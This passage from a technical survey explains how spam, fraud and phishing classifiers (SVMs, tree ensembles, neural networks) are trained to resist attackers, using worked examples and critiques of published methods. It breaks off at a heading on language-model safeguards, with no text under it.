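The designer's distributions for the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs are priors, which express what the designer believes before seeing the attack. Naveiro and colleagues chose gamma distributions partly because a designer can set them with only a best guess and a spread. For a mean m and a variance v, the shape is m²/v and the scale is v/m. Their settings are much narrower than most designers could justify. A mean of 5 and a variance of 0.01 put nearly all the gains between 4.7 and 5.3. A designer who thinks the gain could easily be half or one and a half times the best guess should use a standard deviation of about 2.5, which gives a shape of 4 and a scale of 1.25.

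Distributions with hard limits need particular care. A cost that is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 rules out spammers having found a way to add words for free. Banks and colleagues cite a result from Esteban and colleagues (2020) that an attack has zero probability if it is worse for the attacker than another attack across the whole range the analyst allows. Limits that are too tight can therefore make the filter ignore an attack.

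Past attacks can improve these guesses. Banks and colleagues suggest starting with a notional count αᵢ for each attack and adding the number of times nᵢ it has occurred, so that its probability is

(αᵢ + nᵢ) / Σⱼ (αⱼ + nⱼ)

If a designer starts with one count each for "adds a word" and "does nothing", then traces 20 spam campaigns and finds that 15 added a word, the estimate is 16/22 = 0.73. Tracing campaigns takes work because the filter receives only the altered message, but sometimes the designer can use totals instead. In the two-word example, 4% of spam contained both words before the attack. If 42% of the spam in a later labelled sample contains both, then a is (0.42 − 0.04)/0.76 = 0.5. The sample has to include spam that the filter missed, or the estimate will be biased.

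The designer should then vary the priors and see which verdicts change. In the two-word example with equal penalties, every value of a from 0.026 to 0.947 gives the same verdicts, so a poor guess within that range does no harm. Outside that range, a wrong guess can push accuracy below 0.5.

No choice of a helps if the spammer does something the designer left off the list. Suppose spammers replace "free" with "gratis", a word the filter doesn't track. The filter that blocked both groups then catches no spam. It still blocks 10% of innocent mail, and its accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.45.

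## Building an adversary-aware support vector machine

In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) set limits on how far an attacker can move each feature of a malicious input, then train the support vector machine (SVM) against the most damaging move within those limits. Unlike the naive Bayes methods, this doesn't require the designer to predict what an attacker will do to each input, or even how likely each alteration is.

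Finding that move is easy because a linear SVM's score, w·x + b, is a sum. The attacker wants the lowest possible score, so he lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one, each as far as the limits allow. Let downᵢⱼ and upᵢⱼ be the furthest that feature j of malicious input i can fall and rise. The attack then reduces the score by

sᵢ = Σⱼ [max(0, wⱼ) downᵢⱼ + max(0, −wⱼ) upᵢⱼ]

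and the hinge loss on that input becomes

max(0, 1 − (w·xᵢ + b) + sᵢ)

A malicious input now has to score at least 1 + sᵢ, instead of 1, to incur no loss. Innocent inputs keep their ordinary loss because nobody alters them.

### The free-range attack

Zhou and colleagues propose two ways of setting the limits. In the free-range attack, each feature can move a fraction C_f of the way to its lowest value Lⱼ or its highest value Hⱼ:

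downᵢⱼ = C_f (xᵢⱼ − Lⱼ) and upᵢⱼ = C_f (Hⱼ − xᵢⱼ)

Suppose a filter counts the words "free" and "meeting", each of which can occur 0 to 10 times, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 and b = −0.5. A spam message with four uses of "free" and one of "meeting" scores 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, so its loss is zero. With C_f = 0.2, the attacker can lower "free" by 0.8 and raise "meeting" by 1.8. (The model allows fractional word counts.) The score drops by 0.40 + 0.54 = 0.94 to 0.26, and the loss rises to 0.74. Changing "meeting" lowers the score more, despite the word's smaller weight, because the attacker can change its count by a larger amount.

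The term sᵢ penalizes large weights by an amount that depends on the data. For an input in the middle of every range, it equals ½C_f Σⱼ|wⱼ|(Hⱼ − Lⱼ), so it penalizes weights on features with wide ranges the most. Outliers can stretch these ranges, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles as Lⱼ and Hⱼ. A designer who does this should also clip the training data to the same range. Otherwise the formula forces any feature beyond the range back towards it, even when that makes the input look more malicious.

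With C_f = 1, the attacker can turn every malicious input into the lowest-scoring possible point. No innocent input can score lower, so no set of weights separates the classes. The best solution then sets every weight to zero, which assigns every input to the same class.

### The convex programme

To train the machine, split each weight into two non-negative parts, wⱼ = uⱼ − vⱼ, and solve:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

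subject to

- ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every input
- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − (w·xᵢ + b) + Σⱼ (uⱼ downᵢⱼ + vⱼ upᵢⱼ) for malicious inputs
- ξᵢ ≥ 1 + (w·xᵢ + b) for innocent inputs
- w = u − v, with u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0

Here ξᵢ is the loss on input i. Raising uⱼ and vⱼ by the same amount leaves wⱼ unchanged and never lowers the loss, so some optimal solution has uⱼ and vⱼ equal to the positive and negative parts of wⱼ. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so any local minimum is also global, and standard solvers can find it.

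Zhou and colleagues derive an equivalent programme differently, using linear programming duality, but they give every training input its own copy of u and v. With n inputs and d features, this adds 2 × n × d variables when 2 × d are enough. For 230 emails with 57 features, that is 26,220 variables instead of 114.

The designer can also set the limits for each feature by hand. If a fraudster can't change the cardholder's past spending, both limits for that feature are zero. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest using a separate attack parameter for each feature.

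### The restrained attack

An attacker who moves every feature a long way may end up with an input that is no longer worth sending. In the restrained attack, each feature can therefore move only towards the value it has in some target innocent input t, and no further than

C_ξ (1 − C_δ |tⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |tⱼ|)) |tⱼ − xⱼ|

Both constants lie between 0 and 1. This distance becomes downᵢⱼ if the target value is below xⱼ and upᵢⱼ if it is above, and the other variable is zero. The programme is otherwise the same. Zhou and colleagues used the average innocent input as the target and reported similar results with a randomly chosen one.

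If x = 4, t = 1 and C_ξ = 1, the distance to the target is 3 and the ratio inside the brackets is 3/5 = 0.6. The feature can then move by (1 − 0.3) × 3 = 2.1 when C_δ = 0.5, but by only (1 − 0.6) × 3 = 1.2 when C_δ = 1.

A larger C_δ therefore means a weaker attack, whereas a larger C_ξ means a stronger one. The paper describes C_δ as how much malicious utility the attacker is willing to sacrifice, which misleadingly suggests that a larger value allows more movement. It is easier to think of C_δ as an extra penalty on long moves.

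The ratio also depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to both values in the example raises the limit at C_δ = 1 from 1.2 to 2.64, although the distance is still 3. If x and t have opposite signs, or if either is zero, the ratio is 1 and C_δ = 1 allows no movement. For word counts, setting C_δ = 1 therefore assumes that a spammer can't add any word missing from the original message, which rules out the most familiar attack on spam filters.

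The printed programme has another problem when a feature already equals its target, because one constraint then forces that feature's weight to zero. Suppose a word never occurs in innocent training mail, so its target is 0. Any spam message without the word also has the value 0, so the programme discards what may be the best spam word in the data. Setting both limits to zero in the version above avoids this.

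### Results on Spambase

Zhou and colleagues deliberately tested the machines on attacks that didn't match either model. For each malicious test input, they picked a random innocent input from the test set and moved every feature the same fraction of the way towards it. This fraction is the actual attack strength. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the input becomes a copy of the innocent one, so no classifier could detect it.

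On Spambase, which Naveiro and colleagues also used, they averaged ten runs, each trained on about 230 emails. The table gives accuracy at each actual attack strength, with C_ξ = 1 for the restrained machines.

| Machine | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.884 | 0.812 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.591 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.9 | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.579 |
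| Restrained, C_δ = 0.7 | 0.888 | 0.860 | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.581 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.586 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.597 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.591 |

With C_δ = 0.5, the restrained machine was one point less accurate than the ordinary SVM on unaltered mail, but almost nine points more accurate under an attack of strength 0.5. The attack doesn't alter legitimate mail, so all the accuracy lost to it comes from missed spam. Spam makes up 39.4% of the emails, so these losses mean the attack got roughly another 31% of the spam past the ordinary SVM, but only about another 6% past the restrained machine.

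Small differences in the table mean little because scores vary between runs. The results for the free-range machines come from a separate set of runs, in which the ordinary SVM scored 0.742 at strength 0.5 instead of 0.761. The nine-point gain is well beyond that variation, but the one-point loss on unaltered mail is within it.

The bigger weakness is that the simulated attacker doesn't use any knowledge of the classifier. He moves all 57 features towards an innocent email, even when changing a feature makes the message look more like spam. An attacker who knew the weights would leave those features alone. The test is good evidence that the machine tolerates a wrong guess about the form of the attack, but its accuracy against an adaptive attacker would probably be lower.

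### Results on artificial data

Zhou and colleagues also generated two artificial datasets with two features each. When the classes were well separated, the restrained machine with C_δ = 0.5 scored 1.000 on unaltered data and 0.999 at strength 0.5, compared with 0.748 for the ordinary SVM at that strength. The free-range machine with C_f = 0.9 scored 0.500 at every strength, as expected, because this setting is close to the point where all the weights become zero.

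When the classes overlapped, the restrained machine gained almost nothing. Here Zhou and colleagues fixed C_δ at 1 and varied C_ξ.

| Machine | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.930 | 0.856 | 0.714 | 0.574 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.575 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.932 | 0.860 | 0.719 | 0.575 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.884 | 0.771 | 0.609 |
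| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.859 | 0.848 | 0.807 | 0.687 |

They attribute this to the overlap between the classes, which makes them hard to tell apart with or without an attack. The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because on the same data the free-range machine with C_f = 0.1 gained more than five points at strength 0.5 and lost almost nothing without an attack.

Setting C_δ = 1 is a more likely cause. The features in this dataset lie on both sides of zero, and at that setting no feature can move towards a target with the opposite sign. The machine may therefore have trained against an attacker who could hardly change the data. That would also explain why raising C_ξ from 0.1 to 0.9 made no difference, since C_ξ only multiplies limits that were already close to zero. On web spam, where the features are counts and so never negative, the restrained machine did gain accuracy under attack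 with C_δ = 1.

### Attackers who delete features

Both of Zhou and colleagues' attackers can change every feature at once. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, had earlier considered an attacker who can set any features of an input to zero, up to a small number K, for example by removing words from an email.

The worst case is again easy to find. Feature j contributes yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ to the correct classification of input i, and the attacker deletes the K features that contribute most. Suppose three words in a spam message contribute 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the constant b is zero, so the message scores 2.8. If the attacker deletes the top word, the score falls to 1.3 and the loss is still zero. If he deletes the top two, the score falls to 0.4 and the loss is 0.6.

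To put the sum of the K largest contributions into a convex programme, Globerson and Roweis replace it with

minimise K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, subject to zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Here zᵢ acts as a cut-off, and vᵢⱼ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. With K = 2 and a cut-off of 0.9, the example gives 2 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.4, which equals 1.5 + 0.9. The number of variables in the resulting quadratic programme is proportional to n × d, and Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about 1,000 inputs and 1,000 features.

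This defence spreads weight over many features, so that losing a few does little harm. The free-range defence can instead concentrate weight on fewer features. If the attacker can move a feature further than the gap between the two classes, that feature is no use on its own, and the machine tends to give it little or no weight. The designer therefore has to decide whether the attacker is more likely to change a few features a lot or many features a little.

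Globerson and Roweis tested the method on Spambase with only 50 training emails, and it made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even when no words were deleted. They suggest that the SVM overfitted such a small sample, or that the mail had changed over time. On a second collection, 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, the method outperformed the SVM when up to 20 words were deleted. With more deletions, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

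Globerson and Roweis chose K using a separate sample with the same number of deletions as the test data, which favoured their method because they knew the strength of the attack in advance. In the digit tests, they deleted pixels at random instead of choosing the most damaging ones. With 50 deletions, the best K for telling 4s from 7s was about 25.

The method doesn't directly cover a spammer who adds words. It may still help a little, because it also assumes that words may be deleted from innocent mail. The machine therefore tends to rely less on one or two words that mark a message as innocent, which are the words a spammer would most like to add.

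### How much protection an ordinary SVM already gives

An ordinary SVM also penalises large weights, through the term ½‖w‖². Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that such a penalty is itself a defence against a particular attacker. He can move any of the training inputs, but the distances he moves them must add up to no more than c. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, then minimising the worst-case hinge loss against this attacker is the same as minimising

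c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

Moving an input by a distance r changes its score by at most r‖w‖, so an attacker with a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖ to the total loss. The attacker can always reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified input, which must exist because the data aren't separable. Moving that input in the worst direction adds ‖w‖ to the loss per unit of distance.

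Replacing c‖w‖ with ½‖w‖² gives the same classifier for a suitable c. The conditions for a minimum match when c = ‖w‖/C, where w is the SVM's final weights and C is its constant. With ‖w‖ = 5, C = 1 and 1,000 training inputs, the total budget c is 5, an average of 0.005 per input. A spammer who moved 500 malicious inputs by 0.1 each would use 50, ten times the total budget.

For evasion attacks, the limit on how far inputs can move should apply to each malicious input separately, as in Zhou and colleagues' machine, because a spammer applies the same trick to every message. Xu and colleagues consider it overly conservative to let every input move by the full amount at once. They are right about random noise, which rarely pushes every input in its worst direction.

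The same reasoning lets a designer put a cost table into an SVM. With Lowd and Meek's linear costs aⱼ, an attacker who can spend up to Bᵢ on input i does best to put it all into the feature with the largest |wⱼ|/aⱼ, so that

sᵢ = Bᵢ maxⱼ |wⱼ|/aⱼ

This penalty is also convex, and it depends on the weight that gives the attacker the largest score reduction per dollar. In the earlier fraud example, each month of account age costs $4 and each dollar off the order costs $0.50. If the score falls by 0.05 per month and rises by 0.01 per dollar ordered, each dollar the fraudster spends lowers the score by 0.0125 through an older account or 0.02 through a smaller order. Spending his entire $200 gain on reducing the order would therefore lower the score by 4.0. This slightly overstates the threat, because it assumes he can take $400 off a $380 order. Keeping the limits on individual features as well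 would correct this.

### Kernel versions

Unlike a linear SVM, a kernel SVM can represent a curved boundary. It uses a function φ to map each input into a much larger space and fits a linear classifier there. This mapping makes the worst-case attack harder to compute, because the inputs an attacker can reach form an irregular region in the new space.

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, use a result from Xu and colleagues to enclose this region in a ball. Their attacker can move any input, malicious or innocent, by a straight-line distance of up to ε. For a radial basis function kernel with parameter γ, the mapped input then moves by at most

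ε′ = √(2 − 2 exp(−γε²))

and the worst-case loss within the ball is

max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b) + ε′‖w‖)

With ε = 0.1, the radius ε′ is 0.14 when γ = 1 and 1.12 when γ = 100, out of a maximum of 1.41. When γ is large, a small change to the input can move it a long way in the new space. This fits with Han and Rubinstein's finding on handwritten digits that a large γ stopped attacks by gradient descent but not a better attack.

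Anyone implementing this method from the AAAI conference version would need to correct the sign of the last term. Wu and colleagues printed it as −ε′‖w‖, which would reward large weights instead of penalising them. The later version has the correct sign.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on pairs of image classes, and these results are for telling cars from trucks. The PGD attack takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit, and the C&W attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

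| Machine | Unaltered | PGD | C&W | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel SVM | 75.7% | 63.3% | 47.3% | About 20 minutes |
| Zhou and colleagues' free-range SVM, C_f = 0.1 | 73.7% | 60.4% | 48.8% | About 11 hours |
| Wu and colleagues' kernel SVM | 75.2% | 66.4% | 51.8% | About 20 minutes |

The gain is modest, though it comes with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Random guessing would score 50%, so none of the machines is much use against C&W. On an easier task, telling handwritten 0s from 4s, the new method raised accuracy under C&W from 89.4% to 95.5%. The comparison with the linear machine is less informative, because that machine assumes a different attack. Its long running time may also be partly due to the separate copies of u and v, which would add up to tens of millions of variables for these images.

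The ball in the new space contains many points that don't correspond to any real input, so the method defends against attacks that nobody could carry out. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, say this approach is often over-conservative and instead limit changes to the input itself. If an attacker can move every feature by up to a small amount ε, the score f(x) changes by at most about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, where ‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes of f in each feature. They add this quantity to the loss on each training input. For a linear classifier the slopes are the weights, so the penalty becomes ε Σⱼ|wⱼ|, much like the one for the free-range attack.

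Their method needs a smooth kernel and a smooth loss, so it applies to kernel logistic regression but not to an SVM, whose hinge loss is not smooth. In their tests on images, it made kernel logistic regression more robust, but the resulting model had the lowest accuracy of any model on unaltered images from one of the three main collections.

The choice of loss strongly affected robustness even without adversarial training. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, with changes of up to 16% of the pixel range, kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, while a kernel SVM kept 16.2%. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks, which follow gradients, are tuned for neural networks and may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely, and a separate attack that didn't use gradients revealed a problem with only one approximate type of kernel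 classifier.

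## Training trees and neural networks against a modelled attacker

Zhou and colleagues could find the worst attack on a linear SVM with a formula, because the score is a sum of separate contributions. Neural networks and decision trees don't break up like this, so the designer has to search for damaging alterations during training. Adversarial training does this by looking for the parameters θ that solve

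min over θ of Σᵢ max ℓ(f(x′; θ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model and ℓ is its loss. The maximum runs over every x′ in S(xᵢ), the set of versions of input xᵢ that the attacker could send. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the attacked inputs. If attackers alter only malicious inputs, S(xᵢ) contains just xᵢ when xᵢ is innocent.

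In the two-word example, spam that contains only "free" can also arrive with "thesis" added. In the worst case for the filter, all of that spam arrives as whichever version has the lower spam score, so with the usual logarithmic loss the best filter gives both versions the same score. Together they make up 80% of spam and 10% of innocent mail, so the score is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.10) = 0.89. The filter blocks both and is 85% accurate whether or not the attack happens. That matches the filter designed under uncertainty about the attack, but the designer doesn't have to estimate how often spammers adapt.

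Neural network training usually approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated gradient attack that Wu and colleagues used to test kernel SVMs. Whenever a step leaves S(xᵢ), PGD moves the input to the nearest point inside. After the last step, the training algorithm updates the network on the altered input.

A single large step is faster but gives a weaker attack. Even so, Gallego and colleagues found that a one-step attack cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 99% to 62%.

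A designer with a cost table can define S(xᵢ) as every alteration x′ within the attacker's budget B, W(xᵢ, x′) ≤ B, instead of using the fixed radius used for images. This attacker spends up to B to do as much damage as possible, whereas a profit-seeking attacker uses the lowest-cost alteration that gets past the classifier. A classifier that withstands every alteration within B also withstands the profit-seeking attacker, as long as B is at least that attacker's gain.

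### Cost-aware trees

A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Fraud and malware teams use both methods widely, but neither has a gradient for PGD to follow. An exact attack on a large collection of trees can take up to an hour per input, which is far too slow for training.

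Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, instead account for the attacker when choosing each threshold. The designer first rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. These ratings determine how far the attacker can move each feature, with higher costs allowing less movement. Feature j can fall by at most lⱼ and rise by at most hⱼ.

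An ordinary tree tries every threshold on every feature and picks the one that best separates the classes. The cost-aware version adds three steps for each threshold η:

1. Find the training inputs that could cross it, which are those less than hⱼ below η or less than lⱼ above it.
2. Take these inputs one at a time and put each on the side that makes the split look worse.
3. Score the split on the result.

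The tree then uses the threshold with the best worst-case score. Checking every arrangement would be too slow, since 20 uncertain inputs can be arranged in over a million ways. Placing the inputs one at a time doesn't always find the worst arrangement, but on four benchmark datasets it did at least as well as an earlier shortcut in more than 91% of cases.

This invented example follows the pattern of one in the paper. Four innocent inputs have feature values of 1, 2, 3 and 8, and two malicious ones have values of 9 and 12. The feature can fall by 2 or rise by 1. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is, and a split's gain is how much it reduces that impurity.

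| Threshold | Gain, unaltered | Gain, worst case | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 100% | 67% |
| 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 83% | 83% |

An ordinary tree splits at 8.5, which separates the classes perfectly, but an attacker can move the inputs at 8 and 9 across that threshold. The cost-aware tree splits at 5.5, which misclassifies the input at 8, but the attacker can't move any input across it.

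The worst case for a threshold of 8.5 depends on an innocent input moving from 8 to 9. If only malicious inputs could move, that threshold would be 83% accurate under attack and 100% accurate on unaltered inputs, so it would be the better choice. Chen and colleagues also describe a version of the constraint that keeps innocent inputs fixed, which suits spam and fraud detection better.

The simpler version, in which every input can move, was tested on links posted to Twitter, with about 296,000 examples for training and 127,000 for testing. The 25 features include details of the chain of redirects behind a link and the account that posted it. An attacker can easily add hashtags, but spreading malicious pages over more servers means renting expensive hosting from providers that ignore complaints.

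The table compares boosted trees trained in different ways. The last column shows the average minimum cost of evasion, found by an exact attack. Feature values range from 0 to 1, and moving a negligible-cost feature across that whole range has a cost of 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Innocent links blocked | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| Same limit for every feature, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.070 |
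| Same limit for every feature, 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.109 |
| Same limit for every feature, 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.133 |
| Cost-based limits, 0.03 to 0.09 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.090 |
| Cost-based limits, 0.10 to 0.30 | 92.3% | 12.2% | 0.044 |

The narrower cost-based limits made evasion ten times as expensive as it was against ordinary trees, and they beat the uniform limit of 0.03 on every measure. The larger uniform limits made evasion even more expensive but blocked far more innocent links, so the cost-based limits gave a better trade-off. Widening the cost-based limits made the trees less accurate and easier to evade.

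Even after the tenfold increase, the typical cost of evading the trees was only 0.090, equivalent to moving one negligible-cost feature by 9% of its range. The increase came with a rise in the number of innocent test links blocked, from about 630 to 1,880.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the costs, because Chen and colleagues trained the uniform-limit trees with an older algorithm. On the benchmarks, their new algorithm increased the distance needed to evade boosted trees by an average of 25% over the older one, even without cost information. The ordinary model also had only 30 trees instead of 150.

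### Cost budgets for neural networks

Chen and colleagues' attacker can move every feature to its limit at once. Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits miss the total cost of an attack, and they train neural networks against an attacker with one overall budget. Their search-based attacks can take seconds per input, which is too slow for training, so they adapt PGD to work with prices:

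1. Represent each category as a list of zeros with a single one, so that "phone" might be (1, 0) and "desktop" (0, 1).
2. Allow fractional changes and charge for them in proportion, using the price of the cheapest change to that feature.
3. Take 20 gradient steps, cutting the total cost back to the budget after each one.
4. Update the network on the altered inputs.

To cut the cost, the algorithm shrinks each change by an amount proportional to its price. If δᵢ is the change to feature i and wᵢ is its price, the new change is

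sign(δᵢ) max(|δᵢ| − wᵢλ, 0)

where λ is just large enough to meet the budget. Suppose two features have each moved by 1, at prices of $1 and $4, and the budget is $2. Then λ = 0.176, and the changes shrink to 0.82 and 0.29, which together cost $2. The paper's version leaves out the absolute value signs, which would cancel every decrease.

Some costs are not proportional to the size of the change. Kireev and colleagues give the example of people who pay to share a stranger's good credit history. They assume that each deal halves the distance to a perfect score, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. The designer can make the cost proportional again by using the logarithm of that distance as the feature.

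Allowing fractional changes makes the simulated attacker stronger than a real one. In the card fraud tests, changing the device type cost $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the card type $20. A fraudster with $10 can't change the card type, but the simulated attacker can make nearly half of that change.

With $30, a fraudster can change all three features freely, so a well-trained network should at least match one that ignores them. The trained network may have done worse because the published algorithm doesn't keep the fractions between 0 and 1. At $0.10 each, $30 would pay for 300 device changes on a single order. A designer using this method should add the 0-to-1 limit.

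The same training works when the attacker's budget for each input depends on what that input earns. If the attacker insists on a profit of at least $50, a $40 fraudulent order gets no budget and a $2,000 order gets $1,950. Training then concentrates on the inputs worth most to the attacker.

Without a defence, an attacker could disguise nearly all the test transactions, making an average profit of $125. Training against a fixed budget worked when the attacker had that budget or less. Training with individual budgets stopped card fraudsters who wanted at least as much profit as the designer had assumed. On home loans, training on the assumption that attackers wanted a profit of at least $1 million cut their success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

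Training with individual budgets also helped against attackers with a fixed budget, but training with a fixed budget could backfire against profit-seekers. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend individual budgets when the designer doesn't know the attacker's goal. When the attacker could also change how much an input earns, training still helped, but stricter training didn't consistently help more.

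Before training against a modelled attacker, a designer should check how accurate the classifier is without the features an attacker can change. On the Twitter bot data, dropping those features lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so adversarial training could improve on that by almost nothing. On the home loan data, where attackers could change 28 of the 33 features, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, barely better than guessing.

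### Later work on tabular data

Better attacks can make this kind of training more effective. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes CAA, an attack that combines gradient steps with a slower search. Like CaFA, CAA can respect constraints on the features, and it is up to five times faster than the search alone.

For trees, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses a simpler method than Chen and colleagues did. It attacks a trained model by random search, adds the altered inputs to the training set in an amount equal to 25% of the original data, and retrains the model. On phishing data, the robustness score of boosted trees rose from 0.372 to 0.755, almost matching a random forest's 0.769. But the attack limited changes by a uniform radius instead of by their cost to the attacker, and the score measures robustness to the same attack used in training.

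*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) uses attacker costs to test phishing detectors rather than to train them. All the detectors separated phishing sites from innocent ones very well on unaltered data, but the median evasion cost was only 2 units, with the cheapest single change costing 1. Successful evasions relied heavily on a few influential, low-cost features. Restricting the feature set helped mainly by making some evasions impossible, rather than by raising the cost of all of them. These findings are another reason to examine the low-cost features before retraining.

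### Sampling attacks instead of taking the worst

Adversarial training assumes that the attacker always finds the most damaging alteration. The Bayesian alternative draws attacks from a probability distribution. AB-ACRA draws them when an input arrives. For large problems, Gallego and colleagues draw them during training instead, which requires a classifier with gradients.

Arce and colleagues generalize this approach by treating the attacker as a random channel, p(x′|x, θ), which is the probability that input x arrives as x′ when the classifier has parameters θ. The channel can depend on θ because the attacker may know the classifier.

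For each training input xᵢ, they imagine an altered version xᵢ′ that the classifier has to label correctly. Nobody observes xᵢ′, so they average over the possibilities:

p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) = ∫ p(yᵢ|xᵢ′, θ) p(xᵢ′|xᵢ, θ) dxᵢ′

(The paper's first statement of this formula is missing the prime in p(yᵢ|xᵢ′, θ).) Combining this with a prior p(θ) and taking logarithms gives the quantity to maximise, up to a constant:

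log p(θ) + Σᵢ log E[p(yᵢ|xᵢ′, θ)]

where E is the average over attacks drawn from the channel. The logarithm of an average is awkward to estimate from samples. Arce and colleagues therefore replace it with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger:

log p(θ) + Σᵢ E[log p(yᵢ|xᵢ′, θ)]

Apart from the prior, maximising this is the same as minimising the average loss over sampled attacks. Each training step draws some attacks and updates the network on them. Arce and colleagues use Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over θ instead of a single value. They therefore also average over θ and penalise distributions that are far from the prior.

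Suppose two attacks on an input are equally likely, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The original formula averages the two probabilities, which gives a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69. Averaging the two losses instead gives 1.20. Ordinary adversarial training counts only the worse attack, for a loss of 2.30. Averaging the losses is therefore more cautious than the original, exact Bayesian formula, but less cautious than ordinary adversarial training.

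Ordinary adversarial training is what remains when the channel has no uncertainty. Suppose the channel always produces the most damaging alteration xᵢ* in the allowed set. The average then has only one term, log p(yᵢ|xᵢ*, θ), which is minus the loss on xᵢ*. If the designer also uses a flat prior and looks for the single best θ, the problem becomes

min over θ of Σᵢ max ℓ(f(x′; θ), yᵢ)

which is the formula for adversarial training.

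A designer with a cost table can use ACRA's simulated attackers to build the channel. In the two-word example, suppose half the spammers add "thesis". A flexible classifier trained on many simulated messages would learn the exact probability that a message with both words is spam, which is 0.875. Averaging over likely originals gave 0.84.

### Training in advance or inferring the original

Training in advance teaches the network to label x′ directly, without first inferring the original x. Arce and colleagues prove that this generally gives different predictions from inferring x first, even when both approaches use the same channel.

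Training in advance is also easier to compute. The designer must be able to simulate attacks but doesn't need a model of how common each input is or a formula for the probability of each attack. On handwritten digits, the training defence raised the time per batch from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds and added no time when the network was in use. Inferring the original raised the time per image from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds, even though it compared each image with only 100 stored ones. For small tables of numbers, the increase was only about fivefold, to 3.4 milliseconds.

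Arce and colleagues compared these defences on the digits. The attack took 50 gradient steps and changed each image by a straight-line (L₂) distance of at most 2.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Sampled attacks only | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Half clean images, half sampled attacks | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Mixture of sampled attacks | 0.97 | 0.70 |
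| Inferring the original | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The sampled attacks were one-step gradient attacks with random noise added. The mixture used three versions of this attack with different goals, and 40% of the time it used images with only noise added. Including clean images improved accuracy both with and without an attack. The mixture's lead over the half-and-half version is too small to mean much, because the half-and-half version's accuracy under attack varied by about 0.06 between test sets. Inferring the original image was the most robust method.

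Sampling far outperformed the adversarial training baseline here, but that baseline was weak. The baseline also trained on half clean images and half one-step attacks, but without the added noise. Standard adversarial training normally uses attacks with many steps. Even under a one-step attack, the baseline was only 44% accurate. The results show that adding noise helped a great deal in this setup, but they don't show that sampling beats well-tuned adversarial training.

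The experiment was also small. The network had two convolutional layers and, without a defence, classified 96% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99% for Gallego and colleagues' network on the same kind of digits. The results were less consistent on other data. When predicting Californian house prices, the network trained on mixed attacks had larger errors under the 50-step attack than the undefended network (0.52 against 0.43), although it did better under a combined attack that also targeted the network's uncertainty. None of these tests used feature-change costs, so they are weak evidence about spam or fraud.

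### A safeguard for language models

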